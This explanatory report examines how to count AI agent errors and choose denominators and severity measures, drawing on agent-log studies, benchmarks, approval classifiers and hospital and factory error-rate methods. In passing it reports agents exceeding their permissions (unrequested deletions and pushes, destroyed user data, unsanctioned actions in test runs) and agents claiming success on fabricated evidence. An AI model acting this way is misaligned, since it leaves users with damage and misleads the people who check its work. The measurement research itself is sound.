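# Choosing denominators and severity scales for measuring AI agent error rates

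## What an error rate for an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is a language model with software tools that let it act on a computer as well as write text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses a similar definition. Its examples of actions are running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents.

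Coding agents and computer-use agents are two common types. A coding agent reads and edits the files in a programmer's project and runs commands in a terminal, a text window for controlling the computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. A computer-use agent receives screenshots and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes, so it can use websites and programs designed for people. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early agent of this type, gives ordering groceries, booking reservations and buying event tickets as typical uses.

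When a chat assistant gives a wrong answer, the user can still decide not to act on it. An agent has often already acted by the time it reports back, for example by deleting a file or sending an email. People who build, use or regulate agents therefore want to know how often agents make such mistakes. The error rate depends on what one counts as an error and what one divides that count by.

### One short session

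Suppose a developer opens a coding agent in a project folder and asks it to fix a failing login test. The agent enters a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent. The agent's program sends the request to the model, which outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call. If the model outputs a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the model's input, and queries the model again.

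A *tool call* is one action an agent takes through software, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button. In this session, the agent runs the tests and sees the login test fail. It searches for the code involved, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. The agent has made six tool calls in about 40 seconds. It then writes a short message describing the fix.

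The message ends the *turn*, which is normally one user message and everything the agent does before it stops and hands control back. A turn can be much longer than this one; Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user can type a correction while the agent is busy, and the agent reads it within the same turn, so some turns contain two user messages.

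The developer spends two minutes reading the change and then asks the agent to push it to her own branch. A branch is a separate line of work within a project, and pushing uploads it to a server that the team shares. The agent records the change and pushes it, which takes two more tool calls and 15 seconds. But it pushes to the main branch, from which the company's website updates automatically. Customers receive code that nobody has reviewed, and a colleague has to remove it.

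All of this is one *session*, a continuous exchange between a user and an agent. The product determines where a session starts and ends. Claude Code lets a user resume an old session the next morning, start a new one, or fork the old one, which copies its history under a new identifier. The same week's work can therefore be recorded as one session for one developer and five for another.

The session also contains one *task*, a goal that a user wants achieved. In this case, the goal is a repaired login test on the developer's branch. A task may take up part of a session or span several. If the test had broken again on Tuesday, a second session would have gone to the same task. Teams that test agents define the task in advance and let the agent attempt it several times, because its behaviour varies. Each attempt is a *run*, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a "trial".

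Real sessions tend to be longer than this one. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The sessions average roughly 13 user messages and 110 tool calls, or about 9 tool calls per message. Very long sessions probably pull these means up. The order of events in the example is still realistic, because agents in the dataset usually began a turn by reading and searching, and often ended it with commands that record or push changes.

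### Dividing errors by use

A rate is a count of events divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which the events could have occurred:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{number of errors}}{\text{amount of use}}$$

The *numerator* is the number of errors, which depends on a rule for what counts as one error. The *denominator* is the amount of use. The login session contains one error that matters, the push to the wrong branch, and we could divide it by at least six different denominators.

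| Denominator | Amount in the session | Errors per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 8 | 0.125 |
| Turns | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Hours of agent working time | 0.015 (55 seconds) | about 65 |
| Hours from first message to last | 0.05 (three minutes) | 20 |

One session is too few to estimate a rate, but the arithmetic is the same for a million sessions. Every row describes the same wrong push. The two rows in hours differ by a factor of three because only one includes the developer's reading time, so a per-hour figure means little unless its publisher states which hours it counts.

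The numerator can also vary, because reviewers might count errors differently. A reviewer who counted the release of unreviewed code as a separate error from the wrong branch would record two errors instead of one, which would double every figure in the right-hand column.

### Three meanings of "error rate"

People use the phrase for at least three quantities, and an agent can do well on one of them while doing badly on another.

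*Tool failure* is the share of tool calls that return an error message. It is easy to compute from the logs, but it is a poor measure of harm. The first test run in the login session was expected to fail, because the agent ran it to see which test was broken. Other tool failures are real mistakes with almost no consequences. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that joined two commands with a symbol that the user's version of the Windows command line did not accept. The command failed at once, and the agent then ran the two parts separately.

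A tool call can also do exactly what the agent requested and still cause serious harm. The push to the main branch would have returned success. Tang and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent changed the configuration of a login service and, by the developer's account, destroyed existing user data. When the agent later attempted a similar change, an error message showed the developer that the user accounts were about to be lost again. A count of tool failures would include this later attempt, but would probably omit the earlier change that destroyed the data.

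*Task failure* is the share of tasks, or of test runs, that the agent does not complete. Most benchmarks report it, usually as a success rate. Coding benchmarks typically check whether a set of software tests passes afterwards, and computer-use benchmarks check whether the intended result exists at the end. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's guide to agent testing, the agent may say it has booked the flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation is in the database.

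An agent can fail a task without causing any damage. In OpenAI's tests, Operator succeeded in creating a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of runs. OpenAI attributed much of Operator's trouble on tests of this kind to misreading long, random-looking strings on the screen. The failed runs harmed no users because they took place in a test environment. Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on how the tester wrote the task. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the simulated customer a better result than the answer the test expected.

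Conversely, the login session counts as a success on any benchmark that looks only at the login test.

A *consequential error* is an agent action that departs from what the user asked or allowed and has an effect somebody must bear or repair. Deleting a folder has an effect, but it isn't an error if the user asked for the deletion. The mistyped Windows command wasn't what the user wanted, but it isn't a consequential error either, because it changed nothing on the machine. OpenAI's document on Operator defines a model mistake in much the same way, as an action out of keeping with the user's intent that causes some harm to the user or to others. From here on, this report is about how often consequential errors occur, and it discusses tool failures and task failures only where they might be mistaken for consequential errors.

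This frequency is also the hardest of the three to obtain. A log shows which calls returned errors, and a test script can check whether a task succeeded, but a person or another model has to judge what the user wanted and who had to clean up afterwards.

### Three published figures

The available figures vary widely, as three examples from 2025 and 2026 show. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample to be irreversible. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 test tasks and counted 13 errors. Tang and colleagues studied misalignment episodes, meaning moments when a developer visibly corrected or objected to an agent, and rated 0.07% of them as hard to reverse.

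These figures measure different things, so they don't show that Operator was more than a hundred times as dangerous as a coding agent. Anthropic's 0.8% counts risky actions, whether or not they were errors. Sending an email to a customer, for example, is irreversible even when the email is correct and the customer was waiting for it. OpenAI did count errors, but on tasks it had chosen to resemble likely use, and without the product's confirmation prompts. The 0.07% is the share of visible breakdowns that were hard to undo, so it can't be used to estimate how many breakdowns to expect in a week of work.

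Each of the three teams chose a unit that its data supported. Anthropic sees requests from thousands of customers' systems and cannot reliably link them into sessions, so it analysed single tool calls. OpenAI wrote the test and knew where each task began and ended. Tang and colleagues had conversation logs, in which the developer's objections are the most dependable sign that something went wrong.

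### Who asks, and what they ask

Claude Code users can choose how much the agent does without their approval. In one mode, it asks before every file edit and shell command. In another, it edits files freely but asks before most other commands. In a third, a separate classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it flags as risky. Anthropic puts average use of the product at 20 hours a week. Someone who uses it that much and is considering giving up manual approval wants to know how many bad actions would get through in an ordinary month, and which of them could be undone. An error rate from people who reviewed every command doesn't measure this, because they stopped some of the errors.

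An agent's developers mostly want to know whether a new version does less damage than the previous one on the same tasks. Repeated runs suit this comparison because the tasks stay fixed. They are less suitable once the product is out, and Anthropic argues in its study of autonomy that developers should also monitor agents after release, because tests in controlled settings miss much of what people do with them.

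An auditor checks whether an outsider with the same logs and counting rule could arrive at the published error rate. That requires a written definition of one error, a stated denominator and some account of the sessions that never reached the logs. Baumann and colleagues' method, for example, does not capture sessions in which a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, and they expect this to make the agents look more successful than they are.

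An insurer pricing next year's losses at a firm needs to know how severe errors are as well as how often they occur, since a hundred misfiled calendar entries may cost less than one deleted customer database. The insurer also needs a denominator that the firm can declare in advance and that someone can verify afterwards. A rate per tool call is of little use to a firm that knows how many programmers it employs but not how many tool calls they will trigger.

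## What counts as one consequential error

Two people reading the same log will count the same number of errors only if they agree on what to compare the agent's action with, how large an effect it must have had, whose observations to accept as evidence, and where one error ends and the next begins. Researchers have made these choices so differently that two studies of largely the same sessions report figures that differ by a factor of eight or nine.

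### Instruction, intention and permission

When the agent pushed to the main branch in the login session, it went against an *instruction*, which a rater can confirm by reading the developer's message. If she had written only "push it", still meaning her own branch, the agent would have gone against her *intention*, which the rater would have to infer. If she had said nothing about branches and a rules file in the project barred agents from the main branch, the agent would have exceeded its *permission*, whatever she had in mind.

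Tang and colleagues compare what agents do with what developers instructed and intended. In one case, a developer asked whether a web page could be paginated. The agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls, and the developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. The original request allowed either design, and only the follow-up question showed that the developer probably wanted separate pages. Tang and colleagues attribute 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread a developer's intent to underspecified requests like this one.

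It is debatable whether such cases are the agent's errors. A rater who has seen the developer's complaint will think the original request was clearer than it was. A fairer test is whether someone who had read the conversation only up to the agent's action would have expected the developer to object.

Permission is harder to infer from a conversation, because people rarely list everything an agent may not do. Another developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format, and the agent changed the format. The developer hadn't asked for an edit, so the agent had already overstepped before the developer replied that the whole presentation should be in landscape. Tang and colleagues count such overreach only if the developer objected, so they would leave out an agent's deletion of an unrelated folder if the developer never mentioned it.

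### How much effect is enough

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within the boundaries of a task, without relying on a user to object. It uses about 7,400 small jobs, such as completing a function, deleting a named file or moving a function to another file. Most of the jobs were built from 115 real code repositories. Programs and model judges mark each of 11 kinds of misbehaviour as present or absent in each run.

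The effects of these misbehaviours range from nothing to lost work. One check flags an agent that read more files than the task required, and another flags an agent that removed a file without being asked. Do and colleagues average the 11 figures, which hides this difference in severity. On file-management jobs with GPT-5, two open-source agent programs, smolagents and OpenHands, both averaged 11.91%. But smolagents removed files without being asked in 24% of runs, against 16.5% for OpenHands, while OpenHands made unnecessary changes to the computing environment in 10% of runs, against 1% for smolagents.

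Some of the highest figures concern small effects. In 50.5% of runs on code-writing jobs, smolagents with GPT-5 altered material it should have left alone. The check for these jobs compares only the docstring, a written description at the top of a function, so rewording one sentence is enough to fail. Unrequested new files were less common, appearing in 0% to 10.3% of runs on the same jobs, depending on the agent program and the model. The check for new files treats a stray file of notes the same as one containing a password, although the first takes seconds to delete and the second may force a company to change its credentials.

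In practice, an error is consequential if it changes something outside the conversation (a file, a setting, an account, a sent message, a payment) and someone has to restore it, replace it or live with the change. The time a user spends explaining the request again doesn't count. If it did, nearly every misunderstanding would be consequential and the figure would be a poor measure of damage.

Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer and an agent were visibly at odds, but they labelled only 1,372 of them as damaging the code, the project or an outside system. Setting the threshold at damage instead of objection therefore makes the numerator about 12 times smaller.

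### Who has to notice

Tang and colleagues used 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's conversations with an agent as text files, which some developers publish with their code. The other 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected or objected to the agent's work, with quotations as evidence. This produced 29,896 candidate episodes. The same model then checked each record against its quotations and kept 16,118 (54%).

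Judging by the rejected records, a rater can easily overcount. In 58% of them, the claim depended on something the log could not show. Often the claim was that an agent had never carried out a step, when it might have done so outside what the log captured. In most of the other rejected records, the model had applied its own standard of good behaviour, such as asking before acting, which the developer had not requested.

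Two people then reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be real episodes, a proportion known as *precision*. The results depended heavily on the wording of the evidence check. When Tang and colleagues removed its definitions of the common mistakes, the check kept 74% of records instead of 56%. They reviewed 30 of the extra records by hand, and 27 were false.

Precision doesn't measure what the method misses. A developer who silently fixes the agent's code, or throws it away, leaves no objection in the log. The method also misses some kinds of error more than others, since developers tend to complain when the agent breaks an explicit rule but may just correct a small coding mistake in the editor. A count based on objections therefore depends partly on how closely people watch and how readily they complain. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per turn in editor sessions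 and 0.051 in command-line sessions. They suggest that people work more closely with the agent in an editor. If so, closer observation may explain some of the difference.

The agent is a poor substitute for the user in identifying errors. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents a series of requests, each of which extended the code the agent had written for the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work after every stage, but the agents never saw the results. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent didn't notice the earlier error. An error count based on agents' own reports would omit nearly all of these errors.

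Hidden tests and before-and-after file comparisons don't depend on anyone noticing an error, but somebody has to decide in advance what they should check. In ordinary use, nobody has written such tests, so the best available evidence is a combination of user objections, file comparisons and later repairs to the agent's work.

### Two counts of the same sessions

About seven in ten of the command-line sessions that Tang and colleagues studied come from SWE-chat, which they cite as reporting that users push back in 41% of turns. Yet their own rate for command-line sessions is about one-eighth of that, at 0.051 episodes per turn.

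The 41% appears to date from the first release of the dataset, which contained about 6,000 sessions. An earlier abstract by Baumann and colleagues gives 44%, including interruptions. In the September 2026 version, they report pushback in 45.7% of turns in Claude Code sessions, or 50.2% with interruptions. These higher figures widen the gap. The 41% that appears in the September version is a different measure, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code.

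Tang and colleagues' evidence check explains part of the difference. They kept 53.4% of the candidate episodes from command-line sessions, so restoring every rejected episode would raise their rate from 0.051 to about 0.10 per turn. The two rates would still differ by a factor of more than four.

The two teams also count different events. In SWE-chat, a model labels each user message separately as a correction, a rejection, a report that something doesn't work, or none of these. A developer who sends five messages about one broken button adds five turns with pushback, but perhaps only one episode in Tang and colleagues' data. SWE-chat also counts changes of mind as corrections. Its labelling instructions give "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example, although an agent that wrote tests as requested has made no error. They also tell the model to choose pushback in doubtful cases if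 the message contains a word such as "wrong" or "broken". Tang and colleagues told their model to record only what materially held up the developer's work, and to prefer fewer, better-supported episodes. Neither team has measured how much each difference contributes.

Both definitions can be useful. The SWE-chat labels measure how often people have to steer an agent, and human raters can apply them consistently. Two annotators agreed on whether there was any pushback in 85 of 90 messages. The model that labelled the full dataset was less reliable, matching the agreed human labels 79% of the time. Even perfect labels would count messages rather than errors, and the number of messages about an error depends on how patient the user is.

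### Errors the agent repairs

Agents make many mistakes that no user sees. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored only on the computer's final state. The runs came from seven models, each in three agent programs. Human annotators, working from drafts by a language model, looked for errors step by step. They used "error" only for a problem at one step and "failure" for the outcome of the run.

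Of the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Each of the 1,184 failed runs contained an error that decided its outcome, so about 90% of all runs contained an error, although only 66% failed. By contrast, a definition based on user objections leaves out nearly all of the errors that agents repaired. In Tang and colleagues' data, agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the episodes that the log shows were resolved.

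Most self-repaired errors don't belong in a count of consequential errors. If an agent edits the wrong file, notices, and restores it before anyone else uses it, nothing is left to repair. Similarly, Do and colleagues ignore unrequested temporary files that the agent removes before it finishes.

An error still counts if its effects reached somebody before the repair. If the agent in the login session had noticed its mistake and withdrawn the code after three minutes, customers would still have received unreviewed code for those three minutes. Similarly, if an agent emails the wrong person and then apologizes, the recipient still knows what the email said.

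It makes sense to count fully repaired errors separately. An agent that deletes a folder and restores it from a backup has done no lasting harm, but the same deletion would have caused lasting harm in a project without a backup. The count should also rest on evidence other than the agent's own report, because Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of the failed runs, the agent had claimed success on the basis of fabricated evidence.

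### Errors carried forward

An unrepaired error can damage everything the agent builds on top of it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at the second step. The command failed without a message, and the agent then built an entire website in the wrong place. The first visible sign came at step 23, when the tool that records changes reported that the folder did not belong to a project. A rater could count many errors in this run, one for each misplaced file, or only the one wrong decision that caused them.

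FEATUREARC contains the same pattern on a larger scale. Its 73 tasks have 263 stages in total, taken from the histories of real software projects. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds a command that also waits for the job to finish, and the third lets jobs accept files. A defect in the first command can make all three stages fail.

Wang and colleagues traced failures to the stage that introduced the defect. Earlier defects contributed to 72.9% of the failed later stages, as the whole cause in 47.1% and part of the cause in 25.9%. Once an agent failed a stage, it failed 85% of the remaining stages on average. Counting failed stages would therefore record many errors where the agent had made only one.

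Counting each error once, at its origin, is more accurate. Later damage should count toward that error's severity. Stages that failed only because of an earlier defect therefore add nothing to the count. A stage that failed because of both an earlier defect and a new mistake adds one error.

Raters can apply this rule if they have enough evidence. In a blind check of 90 failed stages, a human reviewer agreed with every inherited-defect label that a majority of three models had chosen. But the reviewer was the study's first author and could consult hidden tests and reference code. Raters who have only a conversation log will sometimes be unable to find the error's origin, and should then date the error from the earliest action they can identify.

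The origin also determines which session the error belongs to. If an agent breaks a setting on Monday and the user discovers it on Tuesday, the error counts towards Monday's session. (Errors can also bunch together in the same project for other reasons, which is a separate problem for rates per session.)

### Repeats and groups of agents

Agents often try the same thing several times. Among the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 24% ended with the agent mainly trying to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps. In another 15%, the agent ended by repeating essentially the same unsuccessful approach. Counting every attempt as a separate error would make an agent that kept trying look far worse than one that gave up at once, even if both had caused the same damage.

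Under Tang and colleagues' instructions, two episodes are distinct if the agent violated different constraints, produced different defects or required different corrections from the developer. Two episodes on a similar topic can therefore count separately. This rule works well for most repeated attempts. For example, five edits that break the same page in the same way need only one correction, so they count as one episode.

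An error should also count as new when the agent repeats it after an objection, even if the constraint, the defect and the repair are all the same. Suppose an agent deletes a folder, the user restores it and tells the agent to leave it alone, and the agent deletes it again. The agent has now disregarded an explicit warning, and someone has to restore the folder a second time.

People reporting test results face a similar choice between counting actions and counting runs. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 16 actions per 100 runs, or 8 affected runs per 100. If some of the actions within a run followed from the same wrong decision, the number of separate errors is between 10 and 19. Readers can see this range if a report gives both counts rather than a single percentage.

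Several agents can also take part in one error. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the main agent handed at least one job to a *subagent*, another agent that it starts and instructs. If the main agent misreads a request to list old branches as a request to delete them, and tells ten subagents to delete one branch each, the ten deletions count as one error because they all follow from one misreading. If one of the subagents also deletes a folder on its own initiative, that is a second error. Tang and colleagues similarly treat a subagent's output as part of the main agent's turn when they prepare their logs.

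### A counting rule for two raters

The following rule combines these choices. It assumes that raters have the conversation, the list of tool calls and, if possible, a record of what changed.

1. **List the effects.** Write down every change that the agent or its subagents made outside the conversation, including changes to files, settings, accounts and running services, and anything sent or paid.
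2. **Find the departure.** For each change, quote the instruction or rule that the agent broke, or explain why nothing in the task called for the change. If the case rests on the user's intention, use only what came before the action, and ask whether a reader at that point would have expected the user to object. Ignore later changes of mind.
3. **Find the cost.** Name what somebody had to restore, replace, pay for or put up with. Leave out time spent explaining the request again. Record fully repaired errors in one separate tally, provided that nobody was affected before the repair, and blocked attempts in another.
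4. **Group by origin.** Treat all effects of one departure as one error, however many files, people or agents it involved. Start a new error if the agent breaks a different instruction or rule, makes a separate mistake, or repeats an action after the user has objected to it.
5. **Assign the error** to the session or run in which the agent first departed from what the user had asked or allowed.
6. **Mark doubtful cases** as undecided, and publish the total with and without them.

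Applied to some of the cases above and in the previous section, the rule gives these counts:

| Case | Consequential errors | Separate tally |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes to the main branch and customers receive unreviewed code | 1 | none |
| A mistyped Windows command fails and changes nothing | 0 | none |
| A change to a login service destroys user data, and an error message exposes a second such change before it takes effect | 1 | 1 blocked |
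| The agent deletes a folder and restores it before anyone needs it | 0 | 1 self-repaired |
| Ten subagents delete ten branches because of one misreading | 1 | none |
| The agent deletes a folder again after the user has restored it and objected | 2 | none |

Anyone who publishes an error count should have two raters independently apply the rule to the same sample, and should report how often the raters agree. Baumann and colleagues' annotators first refined their instructions on 10 examples, then labelled 90 more separately, and only afterwards discussed their disagreements.

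Simple percentage agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Two raters who each flagged 1% of sessions at random would agree on about 98% of sessions, nearly all of which neither had flagged. The sample should therefore contain plenty of suspected errors, and the raters should report their agreement on the sessions that at least one of them flagged.

They should also match individual errors instead of comparing totals. When Tang and colleagues ran a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 500 of their sessions, it found 362 valid episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4. Two raters can reach similar totals like these and still disagree about which events were errors.

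## Counting errors per tool call

Once raters agree on an error count, the easiest denominator is the number of tool calls. Agent programs normally log every call, so nobody has to decide where a session began or what the user's task was. The resulting rate estimates how often an action goes wrong. This is useful when the actions are of one kind, such as payments or pushes to a shared branch, but much less useful when the log mixes a few payments with thousands of file reads.

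### Anthropic's sample of a million calls

Anthropic used the tool call as its unit in its February 2026 study of agent use because it could not reliably link customers' API requests to Claude into sessions. Each request arrives with its context, including the conversation so far, so Anthropic could still study calls one at a time.

Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random and had Claude score each one for risk. A score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. Claude had no fixed criteria for each level, so Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions. It then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Routine checks on whether a system was running averaged 1.1, releasing fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. An average can hide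 large differences in risk within a group, since the web application fixes could include both a corrected typo and a change that takes a shop offline.

Anthropic also reports that about 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

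These percentages don't show how many of the 8,000 irreversible actions happened without human involvement, which could be anywhere from none to nearly all. Humans were also involved in a smaller share of calls on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic's post defines "irreversible" precisely only in a separate appendix. The definition matters because the same deletion can be permanent on one computer and easy to undo on another.

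Anthropic acknowledges two limits that affect any rate computed from this sample. First, long workflows are overrepresented. Suppose five coding sessions make 200 calls each, all reversible, and five customer-service sessions make four calls each, one of which sends an email to a customer. About 0.5% of the calls are irreversible, but half of the sessions contain one. Second, Claude could not distinguish real use from tests. The group with the highest risk score in Anthropic's list, 6.0, consisted of attempts to build hidden ways of stealing access keys, and Anthropic believes that many such actions were security evaluations.

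Nearly half of the tool calls in the study came from software engineering, and most carried little risk. The study doesn't count errors, but it shows what kinds of calls make up the denominator in practice.

### Harmless calls dilute the rate

Suppose agents A and B carry out the same 100 tasks and each make two consequential errors. Agent A makes 1,000 tool calls. Agent B reads many more files and makes 4,000. Agent A's error rate is 0.2% per call and agent B's is 0.05%, so agent B looks four times as safe, although its users had as much to repair.

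Reading more files may well prevent errors, but that benefit should appear in the numerator, as fewer errors. If agent B's extra reading had prevented one of its two errors, its rate would be 0.025%, an eighth of agent A's, even though it would have done half as much damage. A developer who compares two versions of a model by errors per call can't tell how much of an improvement is real unless both versions make the same number of calls per task.

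Wasted calls also lower the error rate per call. Some of the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied ended their runs by repeating an approach that had already failed. Each repeat adds a call to the denominator but, under the counting rule in the previous section, usually adds nothing to the numerator, so an agent looks safer the longer it stays stuck.

### One call can do the work of fifty

The second objection is that calls vary in size. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function that appears in 50 files. The agent can edit the files one by one, which takes 50 calls, or write a short script that changes them all and run it in a single call. If the agent does 40 such jobs and uses the wrong name in two, it has made two errors, however many files each wrong name reaches. The error rate per call is 2 in 2,000, or 0.1%, if it edits the files separately, and 2 in 40, or 5%, if it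 uses scripts.

The work and the damage are identical, but the second rate is 50 times the first. The difference may come from the model's habits or from the tools that the agent program offers. If a new version of the program lets the model edit several files in one call, the error rate per call will rise even if the model behaves as before.

A large call is also harder to assess. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the example of a command that runs a Python script. The command looks the same whether the script prints a date or deletes a folder, so Cursor's safety check, a small agent, can open the script before deciding whether to allow the command. A researcher who has only the list of commands can't inspect the script.

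A main agent can hand a job to a subagent in one call, and the subagent may then make a hundred calls of its own. Anyone who publishes an error rate per call has to state whether this job counts as 1, 100 or 101 calls.

### Dividing only by calls that could do damage

The usual reply to the first objection is to count only the calls that change something. If agents A and B each made 2 errors in 200 such calls, both have an error rate of 1%, and agent B's extra reading no longer affects its rate. But someone has to decide which calls to leave out, and it is often hard to tell from a tool's name whether a call changes anything.

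Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. A tool's maker can attach hints, for example that the tool only reads data or that it may destroy some. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared these hints with their own classification of tools, which runs from R0 (including tools that only read) to R4 (including sending content to outsiders). The hints implied a different class for 118 of 481 tools. For 61 of those, the difference changed whether their system would ask for human approval.

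Neither set of labels is a reliable standard. Waghmare and Sufi work for a small company that is testing its own scheme, and they describe their labels as drafts. Sufi also reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings an AI model had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft labels. Most of the disagreement was about how bad an effect could be, not whether there was one. The draft put 34 of the 150 tools in R0 and 34 in R4, while the review put 29 in R0 and 65 in R4. If agents used all these tools equally often, switching from the draft labels to the reviewed ones would hardly change a denominator of "everything except R0", but it would almost double a denominator of R4 calls and cut the error rate per R4 call by nearly half.

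Labelling tools is too coarse, because the same tool can be harmless or dangerous depending on the request. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore assigns risk levels to individual calls. Its example is a bulk deletion, which can be limited by a filter or apply to everything. Even the text of a call may not show how risky it is. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database command beginning with SELECT normally just retrieves data but can also trigger functions, so it may not be read-only.

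The danger of a command can depend on the state of the computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks whether the destination of a push is public or private, because code that can be routinely uploaded to a private destination may be a leak if uploaded to a public one. The classifier also checks for unsaved work before a command that discards changes.

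The risk of a call can also depend on earlier calls. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded test runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that asked for approval before every call that writes something would have covered 18 of these actions. A rule that also considered what the agent had read earlier would have covered all 29, but only if it treated visits to web pages as possible leaks, since a page request can carry private data to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these visits as ordinary reads, the rule would have covered only 18. A denominator that left out all reads would probably miss such calls. Do and colleagues also list privacy among the concerns when a coding agent reads files that its task doesn't require.

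A simpler option is to include every call to a tool that can change something. This brings dilution back, because agents do much of their work through general-purpose tools such as a command line, which can list a folder or erase it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of about 177,000 MCP tools over 16 months. By the end, general-purpose tools made up half of the downloads, and 94% of those could act as well as read. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but they suggest that a rule based on tools would include many harmless calls.

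The alternative is to have a model judge each call, but then the model's mistakes affect the rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calls could do damage and one of them is an error, so the true rate is 2%. If the model also flags 5% of the 950 harmless calls, it adds about 48 calls to the denominator and the rate drops to about 1%. This problem gets worse as dangerous calls become rarer. If Claude had wrongly labelled one in every 250 reversible calls in Anthropic's sample as irreversible, half of the 0.8% it labelled irreversible would be false positives.

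Even with perfect labels, the restricted rate could mislead, because agents differ in how many risky calls they make. The table adds agent C, which does the same 100 tasks but publishes its work after every small edit.

| Agent | Errors | All calls | Calls that change something | Errors per 1,000 calls | Errors per 1,000 changing calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| B, which reads more | 2 | 4,000 | 200 | 0.5 | 10 |
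| C, which changes more | 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 2.5 | 5 |

Agent C did twice as much damage as the others, yet it has the lowest rate in the last column. Most of its unnecessary changes went well, and each of those lowered the rate. Leaving reads out of the denominator stops them from diluting the rate, but needless risks that turn out well still dilute it.

A restricted rate is still better than an unrestricted one for most purposes if the publisher takes two precautions. Raters should label calls before they know which ones went wrong, because a call that caused damage will always look dangerous afterwards. They should also count an error in the rate only if the call that caused it is in the denominator, and list other errors separately. Otherwise, a leak through a web visit could raise an error rate whose denominator contains no web visits.

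### Opportunities for error in hospitals and factories

Hospital researchers face a similar choice when they measure medication errors. A common denominator is the "total opportunities for error", which *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, a systematic review, defines as all doses given plus all doses omitted. Omitted doses are included because a forgotten dose is an error but would not appear in a list of doses given. A count of tool calls leaves out the calls an agent should have made but didn't. If a developer asks for a backup before a database change and the agent skips it, the log has one call fewer and the missing backup is not counted.

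A nurse can make several errors with the same dose, so one dose can be more than one opportunity for error. In *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?*, Mansouri, Moazzeni and colleagues (2024) observed nurses preparing and giving 525 intravenous doses in three bone marrow transplant wards in Tehran. They counted 1,568 errors, an error rate of 298%. *Observational study on medication administration errors at a University Hospital in Brazil* avoids rates above 100% by counting the doses that had at least one error.

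Mansouri and colleagues instead enlarged the denominator. They listed 17 things that could go wrong with a dose and worked out which applied to each drug. For cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, 10 applied. The potential errors for all the doses added up to 5,347, and the rate became 29.3%.

The longer list has advantages. The most frequent error was giving a drug at the wrong speed, which happened 329 times. This could have happened with every dose, so the rate was 63%. Nurses used the wrong amount of liquid to dissolve a powdered drug only 231 times, but just 253 doses involved that step, so the rate was 91%. A hospital deciding which step to fix first would learn more from these rates than from the raw counts.

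The overall rate, however, depends on how long the list is. If Mansouri and colleagues had added one more check that applied to every dose and that the nurses always passed, the denominator would have grown by 525 and the rate fallen from 29.3% to 26.7%. Five such checks would have lowered it to about 20%, with no change in how the nurses treated patients.

Manufacturers have the same difficulty with "defects per million opportunities", which they calculate by dividing defects by total opportunities (units times opportunities per unit) and multiplying by a million. Suppose a factory finds 50 defects in 1,000 circuit boards. If its engineers count 10 components on each board as opportunities, the rate is 5,000 per million. If they count 100 soldered joints instead, the rate falls to 500, although the boards are the same. Engineers can use the measure to track one production line over time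 if they keep the list of opportunities fixed, but they can't use it to rank two factories with different lists.

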